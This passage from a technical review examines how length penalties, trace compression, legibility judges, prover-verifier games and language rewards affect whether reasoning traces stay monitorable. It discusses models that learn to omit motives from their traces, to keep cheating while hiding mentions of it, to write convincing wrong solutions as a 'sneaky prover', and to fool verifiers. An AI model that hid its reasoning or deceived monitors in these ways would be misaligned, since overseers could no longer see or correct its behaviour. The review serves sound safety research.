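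LEASH's adjustable multiplier helped less consistently. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it beat a fixed penalty by 2.4 points, with shorter responses. On Qwen3-4B with the 8,000-token target, the two methods gave almost equal length and accuracy. Outside math, on the science and general-knowledge questions in GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the milder 12,000-token target shortened Qwen3-4B's responses by 20% without reducing accuracy.

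### A reason that the answer does not need

An invented example shows how SWAP could remove a step that a monitor needs. A model has to calculate the first year's depreciation on a machine, and the reference answer is €2,400. Suppose λ = 1 and τ = 1, and the trace is 50% longer than the median, so P = 0.5. Before the model writes anything, ℓ is −2.0.

| Step | ℓ afterwards | Gain | Share of penalty | Reward |
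|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine costs €12,000, lasts five years and will then be worth nothing. | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0.22 | +0.39 |
| The rules allow two methods. Straight-line gives a higher profit this year, and the manager's bonus depends on profit, so I will use that. | −1.4 | 0.1 | 0.33 | −0.06 |
| 12,000 / 5 = 2,400. | −0.1 | 1.3 | 0.10 | +1.25 |
| Check: 5 × 2,400 = 12,000. | −0.1 | 0 | 0.36 | −0.18 |

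Straight-line depreciation is the usual method, so the model was already likely to use it, and writing down the motive barely changes the probability of the answer. SWAP gives that step a penalty of 0.16, compared with 0.125 under an even split.

Deleting the step also does not reduce the total gain if the model still reaches −0.1 without explaining its choice. The Δ terms of a trace add up to the difference between its highest ℓ and its starting ℓ, so the total is still 1.9. Without the motive and the check, the trace may also fall below the median length, which would remove the penalty of 0.5.

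The two remaining steps are easy to read, and the arithmetic is right. A monitor looking for signs that the model was serving the manager's interests would find none. In real training, a 350-token step would contain many sentences, so a motive written beside a decisive calculation might survive, but the penalty could still remove a motive that took up its own paragraph.

A step's importance for the answer therefore differs from its importance for a reader. SWAP can even penalize a useful admission more than a repetition. If the model wrote that it doubted the figures it was given, the probability of the reference answer might fall. The step's gain would then be negative, and the step would receive a larger share of the penalty than a sentence that added nothing.

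### Checks on the traces themselves

Of the papers that introduced ThinkPrune, LEASH and SWAP, only the ThinkPrune paper measured readability, and none measured monitorability. Hou and colleagues measured the perplexity of ThinkPrune traces on MATH-500, meaning how poorly another language model predicts their text. It barely changed, going from 1.91 to 1.90 for the distilled model, from 1.95 to 2.02 for DeepScaleR and from 2.37 to 2.24 for QwQ-32B. This is some evidence against gibberish or mixed languages. But perplexity does not detect missing steps, and it would probably be low for the fluent postage trace that hid the decisive step.

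Hou and colleagues also used GPT-4o to sort the steps of each trace by purpose. After training, a larger share of the steps applied theorems or did calculations, and a smaller share explored alternatives, rechecked earlier work or presented the answer. They regard the steps that became less common as peripheral. That may be true for solving the problem, but a trace that compares two approaches is also likely to include the reason for choosing one.

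Li, Ma and colleagues counted keywords in LEASH's traces for AIME problems. Average trace length fell to 37% of its original value, while the count of words associated with planning, such as "first" and "step", fell from 30.5 to 9.2, or 30% of its original value. The researchers suggest that more implicit reasoning gradually replaced explicit planning. The count is a crude measure because a model can plan without these words, but anyone monitoring the traces would want to know whether the plans had disappeared from them too.

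The best evidence that a mild design can keep traces useful is still Lewis-Lim and colleagues' finding that the traces of two ThinkPrune models predicted the models' answers as well as before. But those traces shrank by less than half, while Hou and colleagues shortened their distilled model's traces by 65%.

### Dropping words or keeping sentences

Some methods delete parts of existing traces and train the model to imitate what is left, instead of using a length reward. The choice of what to delete therefore directly affects how the model learns to write. *TokenSkip* (2025) describes a standard way to delete single tokens. The method scores every token for importance, keeps those above a threshold that depends on the desired length, and trains the model on the tokens it keeps. Later methods mostly change the scoring. For example, one in *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought*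 (2026) uses signals from inside the model instead of an external scorer.

Deleting tokens can damage the reasoning as well as the prose. *CtrlCoT* (2026) reports that a general-purpose tool for shortening text may discard numbers and operators from math traces, and addresses this by retraining the tool on examples from GPT-4. According to *Not All Tokens Are What You Need In Thinking* (2025), most responses from models trained with TokenSkip ran to the maximum length, which suggests the models had lost the ability to finish.

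A shortened trace may be useless to a reader even when the model still answers correctly. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a problem about the smallest positive cube that is the sum of three consecutive integers. Deleting 90% of the trace left little but a run of digits, slashes and exponent signs, yet the model still gave the correct answer, 27.

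Less extreme deletion also favors symbols over words. *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026) tested a method that kept most of the symbolic computation and removed descriptive and grammatical words. The paper concludes that this does not materially harm interpretability. That may be true for someone checking arithmetic, but a model needs ordinary words to explain a motive.

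*Not All Tokens Are What You Need In Thinking* comes closest among these to an explicit readability constraint. To produce training data, it prompts a DeepSeek model to shorten traces only by removing words, without abbreviating, adding new symbols or changing the word order. This should prevent invented shorthand, though the sentences can still become ungrammatical. Under the prompt, the shortened text also has to be something the DeepSeek model could understand and reconstruct, which is an easier standard to meet than human readability.

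Keeping or removing whole steps avoids broken sentences. *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) finds that deleting tokens, unlike selecting steps, can severely disrupt continuity and readability. Its researchers used a language model to judge coherence because they wanted to train smaller models on the shortened traces.

*Making Slow Thinking Faster* (2025) removes whole steps and puts a placeholder in each gap. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, accuracy stayed at 74% when 80% of the steps were removed. When 90% were removed, accuracy was 70% with the placeholder and 68% with nothing in the gaps. Filling the gaps with "and then" also gave 70%, but the placeholder is better for a reader because it shows that something is missing.

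Methods that keep or remove whole sentences must still choose which ones to keep. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* compared random selection with four methods that rank sentences by entropy, the model's uncertainty about what to write next. Random selection did at least as well in most settings. If accuracy depends so little on which sentences are kept, developers may be able to keep the ones a monitor needs without losing much accuracy.

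In *Correct, Concise and Complete*, Rakotonirina, Pang and colleagues penalize only the tokens after the first correct answer, so they don't need to rank sentences. In the depreciation example, this penalty would apply to the final check but not to the mention of the manager's bonus. If a model explained its choice only after giving the answer, the penalty would still push it to leave the explanation out.

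## Rewarding readability directly

The gentler length penalties protect steps that help a model reach the right answer, but they don't reward a clear trace more than a cryptic one of the same length. A developer can reward clarity by having a judge model score each trace for legibility and adding that score to the reward.

### Adding a legibility score

Combined with Arora and Zanette's length penalty, the reward becomes

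R = accuracy × (1 − α·σ(z)) + λ × legibility

The judge's score runs from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much it counts. (In LEASH and SWAP, λ stood for the strength of the length penalty.)

In the earlier example of four correct attempts of 400, 800, 1,200 and 1,600 tokens, with α = 0.4, suppose the 400-token trace is cryptic and has a legibility of 0.4, while the 1,200-token trace is clear and has a legibility of 0.9. Without the legibility score, they earn 0.92 and 0.76, a difference of 0.16. The score adds 0.5 × λ more to the clear trace's reward than to the cryptic one's, so the clear trace earns more only if λ is greater than about 0.32. The table gives the rewards for several values of λ and includes a clearly written wrong answer.

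| Attempt | Legibility | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptic, correct, 400 tokens | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 1.12 | 1.72 |
| Clear, correct, 1,200 tokens | 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 1.21 | 2.56 |
| Clear, wrong | 0.9 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 1.80 |

With λ = 0.1, the judge's score narrows the gap, but training still favors the cryptic trace. Once λ exceeds about 1.83, the clear wrong answer earns more than the cryptic correct one. At λ = 2, the length penalty also has much less influence. A correct 1,600-token trace with a legibility of 0.95 would earn 2.58, slightly more than the 1,200-token trace, so a judge that scores longer explanations slightly higher could undo the compression.

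Keeping λ at or below 0.6 prevents any wrong answer from beating a correct one in this example, because every correct answer earns more than 0.6 before the judge's score is added. The developer could also multiply the legibility score by accuracy, so that wrong answers earn nothing at any λ. But the model would then get no reward for writing clearly when its answer is wrong, and those are the traces where a reader has an error to find.

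Legibility can decline even with a sensible λ. With λ = 0.5, cutting a trace from 1,200 tokens to 800 gains 0.09 from the length penalty, so the cut raises the total reward unless legibility falls by more than about 0.18. Once all the attempts are shorter, another cut of the same proportion adds just as much, so legibility can decline in small steps. A minimum legibility score, below which a trace gets no reward, would probably stop this decline more reliably than a larger λ.

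The judge may also be too coarse to detect small declines. On the scale of Emmons and colleagues, grades are 0.25 apart, and ordinary traces already score close to the maximum. At the start of training, nearly all attempts at a prompt would get the same legibility score, so only the length penalty would separate them. The legibility score would begin to affect training once some traces had become noticeably less readable.

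A developer could replace the judge's opinion with a practical test. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a weaker model the first part of a trace and measures how well it can continue it. But the paper also counts conciseness as part of legibility and measures it as one divided by the number of tokens. Adding the conciseness measure to the reward would penalize length a second time.

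### Editing traces during training

*CLORE* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) comes close to a readability reward, but uses a model to edit traces instead of scoring them. During reinforcement learning, a small editor model (Qwen3-4B) deletes repetition, illegible or irrelevant passages, and anything after the solution is settled from correct attempts. If the answer is still correct, the edited trace is used in training, and an extra term in the training objective compares it with the original.

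Because the editor only deletes text, the result stays close to what the model would have written itself, which makes it easier to learn from than a full rewrite. Wu and colleagues tested the method on two 7-billion-parameter models, with and without length pressure. The table shows their results averaged over five sets of math problems.

| Model | Length pressure | Tokens, without → with editing | Accuracy, without → with editing |
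|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | None | 3,081 → 2,460 | 52.2% → 52.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Arora and Zanette's penalty | 2,816 → 2,640 | 51.7% → 51.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | ThinkPrune | 2,723 → 2,302 | 50.3% → 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | None | 963 → 597 | 43.8% → 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Arora and Zanette's penalty | 347 → 257 | 38.4% → 37.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | ThinkPrune | 755 → 547 | 44.1% → 43.3% |

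Editing reduced the average trace length in all six cases and changed accuracy by at most two points. When Wu and colleagues dropped the term that compares edited traces with the originals, traces shrank the most, but accuracy fell on most test sets. The term therefore seems to limit the shortening.

Several commercial language models then judged the traces of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found a smaller amount of illegible material after training with the editor. This is encouraging, since a trace can evidently be made clearer and shorter at the same time. But the judges looked for illegible and irrelevant content as a single category, and the editor deletes both. In the depreciation example, the remark about the manager's bonus is irrelevant to the calculation, so an editor following these instructions might well remove it, which would make the trace more readable but less useful to a monitor.

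### Prover-verifier games

The idea of training a model to write for a weaker reader predates these experiments. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapted a game that Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. One model, the prover, writes a solution to a math problem, and a smaller model, the verifier, scores how likely the solution is to be correct. The verifier stands in for a person who has to check work they could not have produced.

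A prover's solutions are perfectly checkable under two conditions. Completeness means the prover always writes correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write. Real models meet neither condition exactly, so Kirchner and colleagues aimed for a prover that is usually correct and convincing and a verifier that is hard to fool.

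They used models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school math problems with known answers, and trained the two players on separate halves of the problems. Each round went as follows:

1. The verifier learns to rank correct solutions above wrong ones. It sees equal numbers of both, written by the original prover and the provers from earlier rounds.
2. The prover trains by reinforcement learning. Its prompt tells it at random to be either helpful or sneaky. A helpful prover has to write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky one has to write wrong solutions that convince it.
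3. Both models return to their starting weights. The new solutions join the verifier's training data, and the next round begins.

The sneaky prover gives the verifier practice at detecting deception. Without it, the verifier might learn to accept anything that looks like a correct solution.

Kirchner and colleagues compute the prover's reward by first subtracting the average verifier score of a batch from each solution's score. A solution at or below the average receives −1. A solution above the average receives the difference if its correctness fits the prover's role, and minus the difference if it doesn't. For example, if the verifier gives four solutions scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the average is 0.5. The first two solutions receive 1.5 and 0.5 if their correctness fits the prover's role, or −1.5 and −0.5 if it doesn't, and the last two each receive −1.

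| Solution | Score relative to average | Reward for helpful prover | Reward for sneaky prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, very convincing | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Wrong, fairly convincing | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Correct, unconvincing | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong, very unconvincing | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

For the helpful prover, a correct but unconvincing solution earns less than a wrong one that is fairly convincing. The researchers chose this reward after one that put correctness first worked less well. With the correctness-first reward, the number of steps the sneaky prover needed to fool the verifier did not rise steadily from round to round. The researchers suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers quickly settled into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to check the math.

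### The legibility tax

For comparison with the game, Kirchner and colleagues also trained a prover on correctness alone. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible. Human contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. They judged the original model's solutions reliably, but they became slower and less accurate with solutions from later in training, especially on problems that the model could not reliably solve.

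Contractors found the helpful prover's solutions easier to check as the rounds went on. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as they judged the original model's, and the prover solved substantially more problems than that model. It solved fewer than the prover trained on correctness alone, a difference the researchers call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the helpful prover's accuracy at 60% and the other prover's at 80%, a tax of 20 percentage points.

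The true loss of accuracy may be smaller than measured. Kirchner and colleagues point out that they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model's solutions were less accurate but more readable. Their prover also had to use the same text to work out the answer and to present it, which may have limited its accuracy. On the other hand, they tested only one set of fairly easy problems.

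The human results are still the best reason to take legibility rewards seriously, because the contractors took no part in training. Writing for a small model also made the solutions easier for people to check, even though people and small models could easily have needed different things. But the experiment had no length penalty, and the unreadable solutions it was designed to prevent were long, so it doesn't show whether the same reward would preserve readability in a model also rewarded for brevity.

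The method also requires a verifier of the right size. Training worked when the verifier's pretraining compute was between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers with poor legibility. When the verifier was as large as the prover, accuracy was high but the solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very weak verifier may be unable to check the work, and that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself.

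Another drawback is that the helpful and sneaky provers are the same model with different prompts, so a developer who deployed the helpful prover would be deploying a model that had also practiced writing convincing errors. Over the rounds, the mistakes in the sneaky solutions went from obvious to subtle, such as translating words into the wrong equation, and contractors caught fewer of them. The contractor result comes from a pilot study with design flaws, but the examples show the same trend.

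### A separate translator

Kim and Lee try to avoid the legibility tax by splitting the prover in two. They first train a solver to get the right answer, then freeze its weights. A translator rewrites the solver's solution so that a small verifier can check it, and must keep the solver's final answer. A sneaky translator, which receives the correct answer so that it can avoid it, tries to write convincing proofs of wrong answers. As in the original game, the verifier trains on the output of both translators.

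The solver and both translators started from Llama-2-7b-chat, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, and the verifier from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. On 1,024 grade-school math problems, the results were:

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, trained in a game like the original | 22.3% |

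The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, and accuracy fell by about one problem. The sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, so the verifier had become more robust.

These results show that a translator can preserve accuracy, but they do not show how much easier its solutions are to read. Kim and Lee did not test readability with people, and report only that the translations generally became shorter and better structured over the rounds. They also acknowledge that the comparison may favor their method, because their single prover had to write its proof without first reasoning in a chain of thought. That alone might explain much of its low score.

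A translator also adds tokens instead of reducing accuracy, because the system has to write both the original and the translation. If a length penalty had cut the solver's trace to 400 cryptic tokens and the translator turned it into 1,200 clear ones, the system would write 1,600 tokens in total, compared with 1,200 if the solver had written the clear trace itself. A developer could save money by translating only the traces that someone intends to read.

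The rewards also encourage the translator to defend the solver's wrong answers fairly well rather than make their flaws obvious. The translator has to keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong, and it earns −2 if it corrects the answer or writes a version that the verifier finds less convincing than average. A more convincing version loses only its normalized verifier score, which can't exceed about 1.7 with the four attempts per prompt that Kim and Lee used. Kim and Lee recognize in their proof that both translators then have to get the verifier to accept a wrong answer. The game depends on the verifier becoming good enough to prevent this.

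### What a translation leaves out

A translated solution is much more useful for checking whether the answer is right than for monitoring how the model reached it. Kim and Lee call a translator faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, which is a much weaker requirement than accurately reporting the factors that determined the answer.

In the depreciation example, the solver might write that straight-line depreciation raises this year's profit and the manager's bonus. A translator could replace this with a clear calculation of 12,000 / 5 = 2,400. The verifier would accept it and the answer would match, but the translation would omit the motive. If compression had already removed the motive from the solver's trace, the translator could not restore it. It could supply a plausible reason, but its reward would not depend on whether the solver had used it.

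Kirchner and colleagues draw the same distinction. In their view, an explanation describes how the model reasoned, whether or not the reasoning was correct. A legible solution lets a reader check the result, however the model found it, so a developer can have either one without the other.

One advantage of a separate translator for monitors is that nobody has to train the solver's trace to look readable. Kirchner and colleagues suggested a translator partly for this reason, warning that any optimization pressure on the chain of thought could make a model more likely to hide its intentions. A monitor can still read the solver's original trace beside the translation, unless a length penalty has made that trace unreadable.

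### Training a model to look good

The main objection to a legibility reward is that it reinforces the appearance of good reasoning, and a model may learn to produce only that. Kirchner and colleagues tested an extreme case in which the prover was assigned no role and was rewarded only with the verifier's score. The prover learned to write wrong solutions that scored well, and the researchers ended each round once the prover's accuracy fell below 20%.

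Retraining the verifier on the prover's tricks generally increased the number of steps the prover needed to find new ones, and some verifiers eventually went 8,000 steps without being fooled. But contractors got no better at judging the solutions from one round to the next, though this result also comes from a flawed pilot study.

A fixed judge in a legibility reward is like a verifier that is never retrained. Accuracy would be safer than in this test because the rest of the reward still depends on correct answers, but nothing comparable protects legibility. Researchers could retrain the verifier easily because an answer key showed which solutions were wrong. To retrain a readability judge, a developer would need people to identify the traces that only looked clear.

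The danger is greater if the judge penalizes a trace for what it reveals. If traces that mention cheating are penalized, a model can avoid the penalty either by solving the task honestly or by cheating without writing about it. If cheating also helps it pass the tests, cheating without writing about it earns more total reward.

Training can have this effect even when it never scores the trace. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes how penalizing a model for mentioning cheating in its output can also remove such mentions from its trace, while the model goes on cheating. One reason is the shared weights that Korbak and colleagues pointed to. Another is that the same content tends to appear in both the output and the trace, so discouraging it in the output makes it rarer in the trace. A judge that reads the trace would apply this pressure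 directly.

Some developers avoid the problem by not training on the chain of thought. Anthropic (2025) stated that it had continued this practice for Claude Opus 4.5, in a note added to the model's system card in December 2025.

### Judging style without judging content

A defender of legibility rewards can reply that a judge can score a trace's style without considering what the trace reveals. *ReFIne* (2025) prompts QwQ-32B to judge this way, treating all equations as plain text, ignoring whether the math is correct, and deciding only which of two traces is easier to follow. The judge looks for a concrete plan, sentences that follow from one another, little repetition, terms introduced before use, and a clear progression. The paper uses the judge to compare finished traces, but a developer could turn the judge's preferences into a reward.

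The four postage traces show how far this reply works. A judge of style should give a high score to the concise trace in which the model openly states that it will hard-code the three prices, because the sentences are clear, and a low score to the cryptic one. Admitting the cheat doesn't lower the legibility score, so the judge gives the model no direct reason to hide it. In this respect, a judge of style is better than one that punishes bad intentions.

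A judge that scores only style should give a fluent trace a high score even if the trace leaves out the model's cheating. If the model deletes an admission of cheating, the trace gets shorter and stays just as readable, so its total reward rises. The judge keeps the remaining text readable, but it can't stop a length penalty from removing content.

The instruction to ignore content may not fully work either. *ReFIne*'s judge gives higher scores to traces that don't meander, and second thoughts, doubts about the data and remarks about motives can all look like meandering. Before training, a developer could test for this by having the judge score pairs of traces that match in length and style but differ in whether they contain an admission. If the traces with admissions scored lower on average, the reward would train the model to leave admissions out.

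To judge whether the reasoning covers the important steps, a judge would have to recognize from the content which steps mattered, and that is difficult even when no steps are missing.

### Judged and actual importance

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether language models can tell from the text of a trace which steps influenced the answer. They measured the importance of a step by its effect on the model's chance of reaching the answer it eventually gave:

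importance of a step = chance of that answer with the step − chance of that answer before the step

They estimated these chances by stopping the trace after each step, having the model finish it 50 times and counting how often it reached the same answer. They called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure it had changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. SWAP's gains serve a similar purpose without resampling.

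In a trace for one geometry problem, the model twice wondered whether it had made a mistake, and the two remarks look almost equally important on the page. The first, about how it had set up the problem, did not change the chance of its final answer. The second, about the coordinates of one point, uncovered a wrong sign and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%.

For the main test, Qwen3-1.7B wrote solutions to math problems with its thinking mode off. Du and colleagues then asked larger language models to judge which steps were consequential; only about 2% were. Because resampling is imprecise, even a perfect judge could not get a perfect score, so the researchers calculated the highest score possible. The best judge without special training reached about a ninth of that score on problems from the main datasets and about a sixth on problems from a separate dataset.

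The researchers also trained models, called critics, to predict how important each step is. The critics did much better on responses with wrong answers. In those responses, 55–60% of the steps that the stronger critics ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential, close to the ceiling. In responses with correct answers, only 8–16% were, against a ceiling of 72%. Larger critics were hardly better than small ones, which suggests that the text contains little of the information needed to predict a step's importance.

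Du and colleagues suggest that the better results on wrong answers may be partly misleading. The non-thinking model often made up its wrong answer at the end, so a critic could succeed by pointing to the step where it appeared. Obvious mistakes may also be easier to spot than the idea that solved a problem.

They then applied their measure to a version of the hint test. Qwen3-1.7B, now with its thinking mode on, read 100 stories whose authors most people had judged to be in the wrong. Without a hint, the model disagreed with that verdict 37% of the time. When the prompt suggested that the author was not in the wrong, it disagreed 95% of the time. With the hint, the share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%. In most responses to the hinted prompt, the model's verdict was practically settled before it wrote its first step, and a reader could not have learned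 this from the later steps, however clear they were.

Under this measure of importance, a logically necessary step can count as unimportant because a capable model would write some version of it every time. A judge that marks such a step as essential is right about the argument. The tests also used small models and mostly math. Readable traces can still be useful, since a person can check a clear calculation without knowing how much each line influenced the model.

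A good legibility reward is harder to design if only about 2% of steps are consequential and the judge can't find them, because the reward then mostly reflects how clearly the model writes the other 98%. A model could leave the decisive step cryptic, write nearly everything else well and lose very little reward. A developer could use resampling to find the consequential steps and give them more weight, but with 50 completions per step and dozens or hundreds of steps per trace, that would take far more compute than the length penalty saves.

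### Rewarding disclosure

Some researchers reward a trace for revealing particular information, whatever its style. In *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), each training prompt contains an intervention that could push the model toward a target answer. A language model with fixed weights reads only the answer to check whether the model being trained gave the target answer. Separately, it reads only the trace to check whether the model being trained openly cites the intervention as a reason and commits to the target.

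The model earns the highest reward when both checks are positive, a penalty when only one is, and nothing when neither is. Hiding the influence therefore lowers the reward, which reverses the incentive created by a judge that punishes bad intentions. But the model also earns more by following the intervention and admitting it than by ignoring the intervention, so a developer using this reward would need to check that the model had not become easier to sway.

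*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) deals with rewards that accidentally favor the wrong behavior, such as passing narrow tests instead of repairing the code. It proposes using the model's attempts during training to infer a description of what the reward favors. In a new training run, the developer includes that description in the prompt when generating traces, but removes it when training the model on them. The model should learn to mention what the reward favors without being prompted, so a monitor could see that it was trying to pass the tests.

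Both methods give the model a reason to write down something that a length penalty would otherwise remove, but they may not work for influences that training did not cover. MacDermott and colleagues tried a method with a similar aim, rewarding a monitor's correct predictions, and it did not reliably improve monitorability. So developers would have to test whether the model discloses kinds of influence that were absent from training.

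## Keeping the trace in human language

A language check is a safeguard that needs less computation than a legibility judge. It counts words or runs a small classifier to see whether a trace stays in the language of the prompt, so a developer can apply it to every attempt during training with little overhead. The result doesn't depend on the trace's content, so an admission of cheating in plain English passes as easily as arithmetic. But the check catches only some kinds of unreadable text, and keeping a model to one language can make the model less accurate.

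### Why models mix languages

*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) reports how often models switched between Chinese and English in their solutions to MATH-500 problems, ignoring formulas. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, trained on human examples and preferences, switched on 8.8% of the problems written in Chinese. QwQ-32B-Preview, a model from the same family that Alibaba trained with reinforcement learning on checkable answers, switched on 77.4% of them. QwQ almost never switched when the problem was in English.

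The researchers also tracked a very small reasoning model during reinforcement learning. It mixed languages more as training went on, and among attempts at the same problem, those that mixed languages were correct more often. GRPO therefore gave those attempts higher advantages, which made mixing more likely.

Some language switches save tokens. In a Chinese sentence about dividing by zero, QwQ-32B-Preview used the English word "undefined", which is a single token. The two Chinese equivalents each take two tokens and are more ambiguous. The model also used English for technical terms such as "polynomial long division" and for stock phrases such as "wait a minute". When it was stuck, it sometimes changed language entirely, and often still failed to solve the problem. A length penalty would further encourage a model to use whichever word takes the fewest tokens, regardless of language.

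### Counting words in the target language

DeepSeek-AI met this problem in R1-Zero, whose traces sometimes combined English and Chinese. For R1, *DeepSeek-R1* describes an additional reward:

language reward = words of the trace in the target language / all words in the trace

DeepSeek-AI added this score directly to the rest of the reward, for both reasoning problems and other tasks. A 1,000-word English trace with 50 Chinese words gets a score of 0.95.

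Whether the language reward outweighs a length penalty depends on how much the attempts differ in length. Suppose a model can save one token by replacing one word of the 1,000-word trace with a foreign word. The replacement lowers the language reward by 0.001. Under Arora and Zanette's penalty with α = 0.4, saving a token near the mean length raises the reward by about 0.1 divided by the standard deviation of the lengths. With a standard deviation of 447 tokens, as in the earlier example, the increase is about 0.0002, so the model gets more total reward by staying in English. If the standard deviation falls to 50 tokens as the attempts become more similar in length, the increase is 0.002, and the model gets more by using the foreign word. A language reward that works early in training could therefore be too weak later.

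DeepSeek-AI tested the reward on a distilled 7-billion-parameter model. Language consistency gradually declined during reinforcement learning without the reward but remained stable with it. The reward left accuracy about the same in math and slightly lower in coding. DeepSeek-AI accepted this loss because people prefer readable traces. The test had no length penalty like Arora and Zanette's, so the coding loss is an estimate of how much the reward lowers accuracy when the model is free to write at length.

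The finished R1 still mixed languages. When Li and colleagues gave it math problems in Chinese, 27.1% of its answers switched languages, compared with 10.9% for R1-Zero, which had trained without the language reward. They suspect this unexpected result comes from their sampling method, which always took the most likely next token. However, only 0.38% of R1's tokens were in the wrong language, compared with 0.82% of R1-Zero's. DeepSeek's reward depends on the share of foreign words, not the number of switches, so a model can score well while using single foreign words in many traces.

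The language reward counts words, which gives a model no direct reason to hide a motive, but another part of R1's training might. A safety reward model scored the entire response for harmful content, including the trace, and this kind of pressure can teach a model to leave out incriminating text. DeepSeek-AI scored helpfulness only on the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning. Developers can copy the language reward without copying the safety reward on the trace.

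### A classifier instead of a count

The French company Mistral saw English, Chinese and Russian words mixed together in early training runs for its first reasoning model. According to *Magistral* (2025), the mixed traces were coherent, but users would not want them. Mistral's solution has three parts:

1. It translated 10% of its English training problems into French, Spanish, Italian, German, Chinese and Russian.
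2. For each attempt, it removed formulas and code blocks from the problem, the trace and the answer, then ran fastText, a small text classifier, on each of the three to identify its language.
3. If all three were in the same language, the attempt earned an extra 0.1.

A correct answer in the required format earns 1.0 before this bonus and a wrong one earns 0.1, so consistent language can't make a wrong answer worth more than a correct one. The bonus equals Mistral's maximum length penalty, which applies only to responses close to the length limit.

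DeepSeek's count lowers the reward for every foreign word, including technical terms that any reader would understand. A classifier labels the text as a whole, so a long Chinese trace with a few English terms would probably still get the bonus. A long English trace with a short Chinese passage might get it too, even if that passage contained the decisive step. Because a trace either passes or fails, partial improvement doesn't increase the reward.

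Mistral reports that the model followed the user's language with little language mixing and kept its reasoning performance. It could also reason in languages that were not among the translations. On AIME 2024, Magistral Medium scored 73.6% in English, 69.3% in Spanish, 65.0% in Russian and 63.7% in Chinese. Mistral suggests that constraining the language of the reasoning may explain the lower scores. But the starting model had a roughly similar gap between languages, so the reward may have caused little of the gap.

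### Filters and decoding constraints

A reward changes what a model tends to write, but it does not rule anything out. A developer can also remove traces that mix languages from the examples the model learns to imitate, or block foreign words as the model writes.

DeepSeek-AI filtered reasoning traces at two stages. Before R1's reinforcement learning, it collected correct traces from R1-Zero and discarded those with repetition or mixed languages. People rewrote some traces in a conversational style. A language model rewrote more in the same style and translated them into the language of the question, and people checked the results. Later, DeepSeek-AI generated about 600,000 new examples, keeping only correct ones and removing traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks.

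Filtering the initial examples did not keep the language stable. The 7-billion-parameter model in DeepSeek's experiment learned from the same examples as R1, but its traces still became less consistent in language during reinforcement learning without the language reward. A filter can also make the examples less varied. In Li and colleagues' tests, longer traces switched languages slightly more often per token, so a filter probably discards more solutions to hard problems than to easy ones.

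Another drawback of rewriting is that the first-person style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, as *DeepSeek-R1* warns. The paper adds that this style mostly reflects the developers' choices. A trace can therefore sound like someone thinking aloud because the model learned from edited examples, so readers can infer little from its style about whether it is faithful.

Before the model picks each token, a decoding constraint removes every token in the unwanted language from the options. This works on a model that has already finished training and does not reward the model for changing its reasoning, so it puts no optimization pressure on the trace. But it may block the word the model was about to use and force the model into a worse line of reasoning.

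| Check | When it applies | Main weakness | Problem with code and math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language reward | During reinforcement learning | The model can still mix languages if this earns more in other ways | The developer must decide how to count formulas and variable names |
| Filter on training samples | Before the model imitates the samples | Later reinforcement learning can undo it | A ban on code blocks also removes useful drafts |
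| Decoding constraint | Whenever the model writes | It can block a word that the model needs | A ban on English words blocks programming keywords unless the developer exempts them |

Code and math are difficult for all three because they look much the same in every language. A Chinese programmer, for example, still writes "return" and "while" in English. DeepSeek's filter removed traces with code blocks, while Mistral's classifier skipped only the code blocks. Skipping them avoids penalizing legitimate notation, but a model could then put its reasoning in code comments, in any language or shorthand, and still receive the bonus.

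Simple rules for telling languages apart can also fail. Li and colleagues separated English from Chinese by checking whether the characters belonged to ASCII, a basic character set that includes the unaccented Latin alphabet. That is enough for a study of two languages, but as a general check it would accept most Italian words as English, along with the "trf" and "hc" of the cryptic postage trace. A dictionary would catch those abbreviations, but it would also reject variable names and chemical notation for molecules.

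### What one language costs

Li and colleagues tested a decoding constraint that allowed QwQ-32B-Preview to write only Chinese when the problem was in Chinese. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 5.6 percentage points (p = 0.0017). On fill-in-the-blank problems from the Chinese college entrance examination, the same constraint improved accuracy, even though the model tended to switch to English without it.

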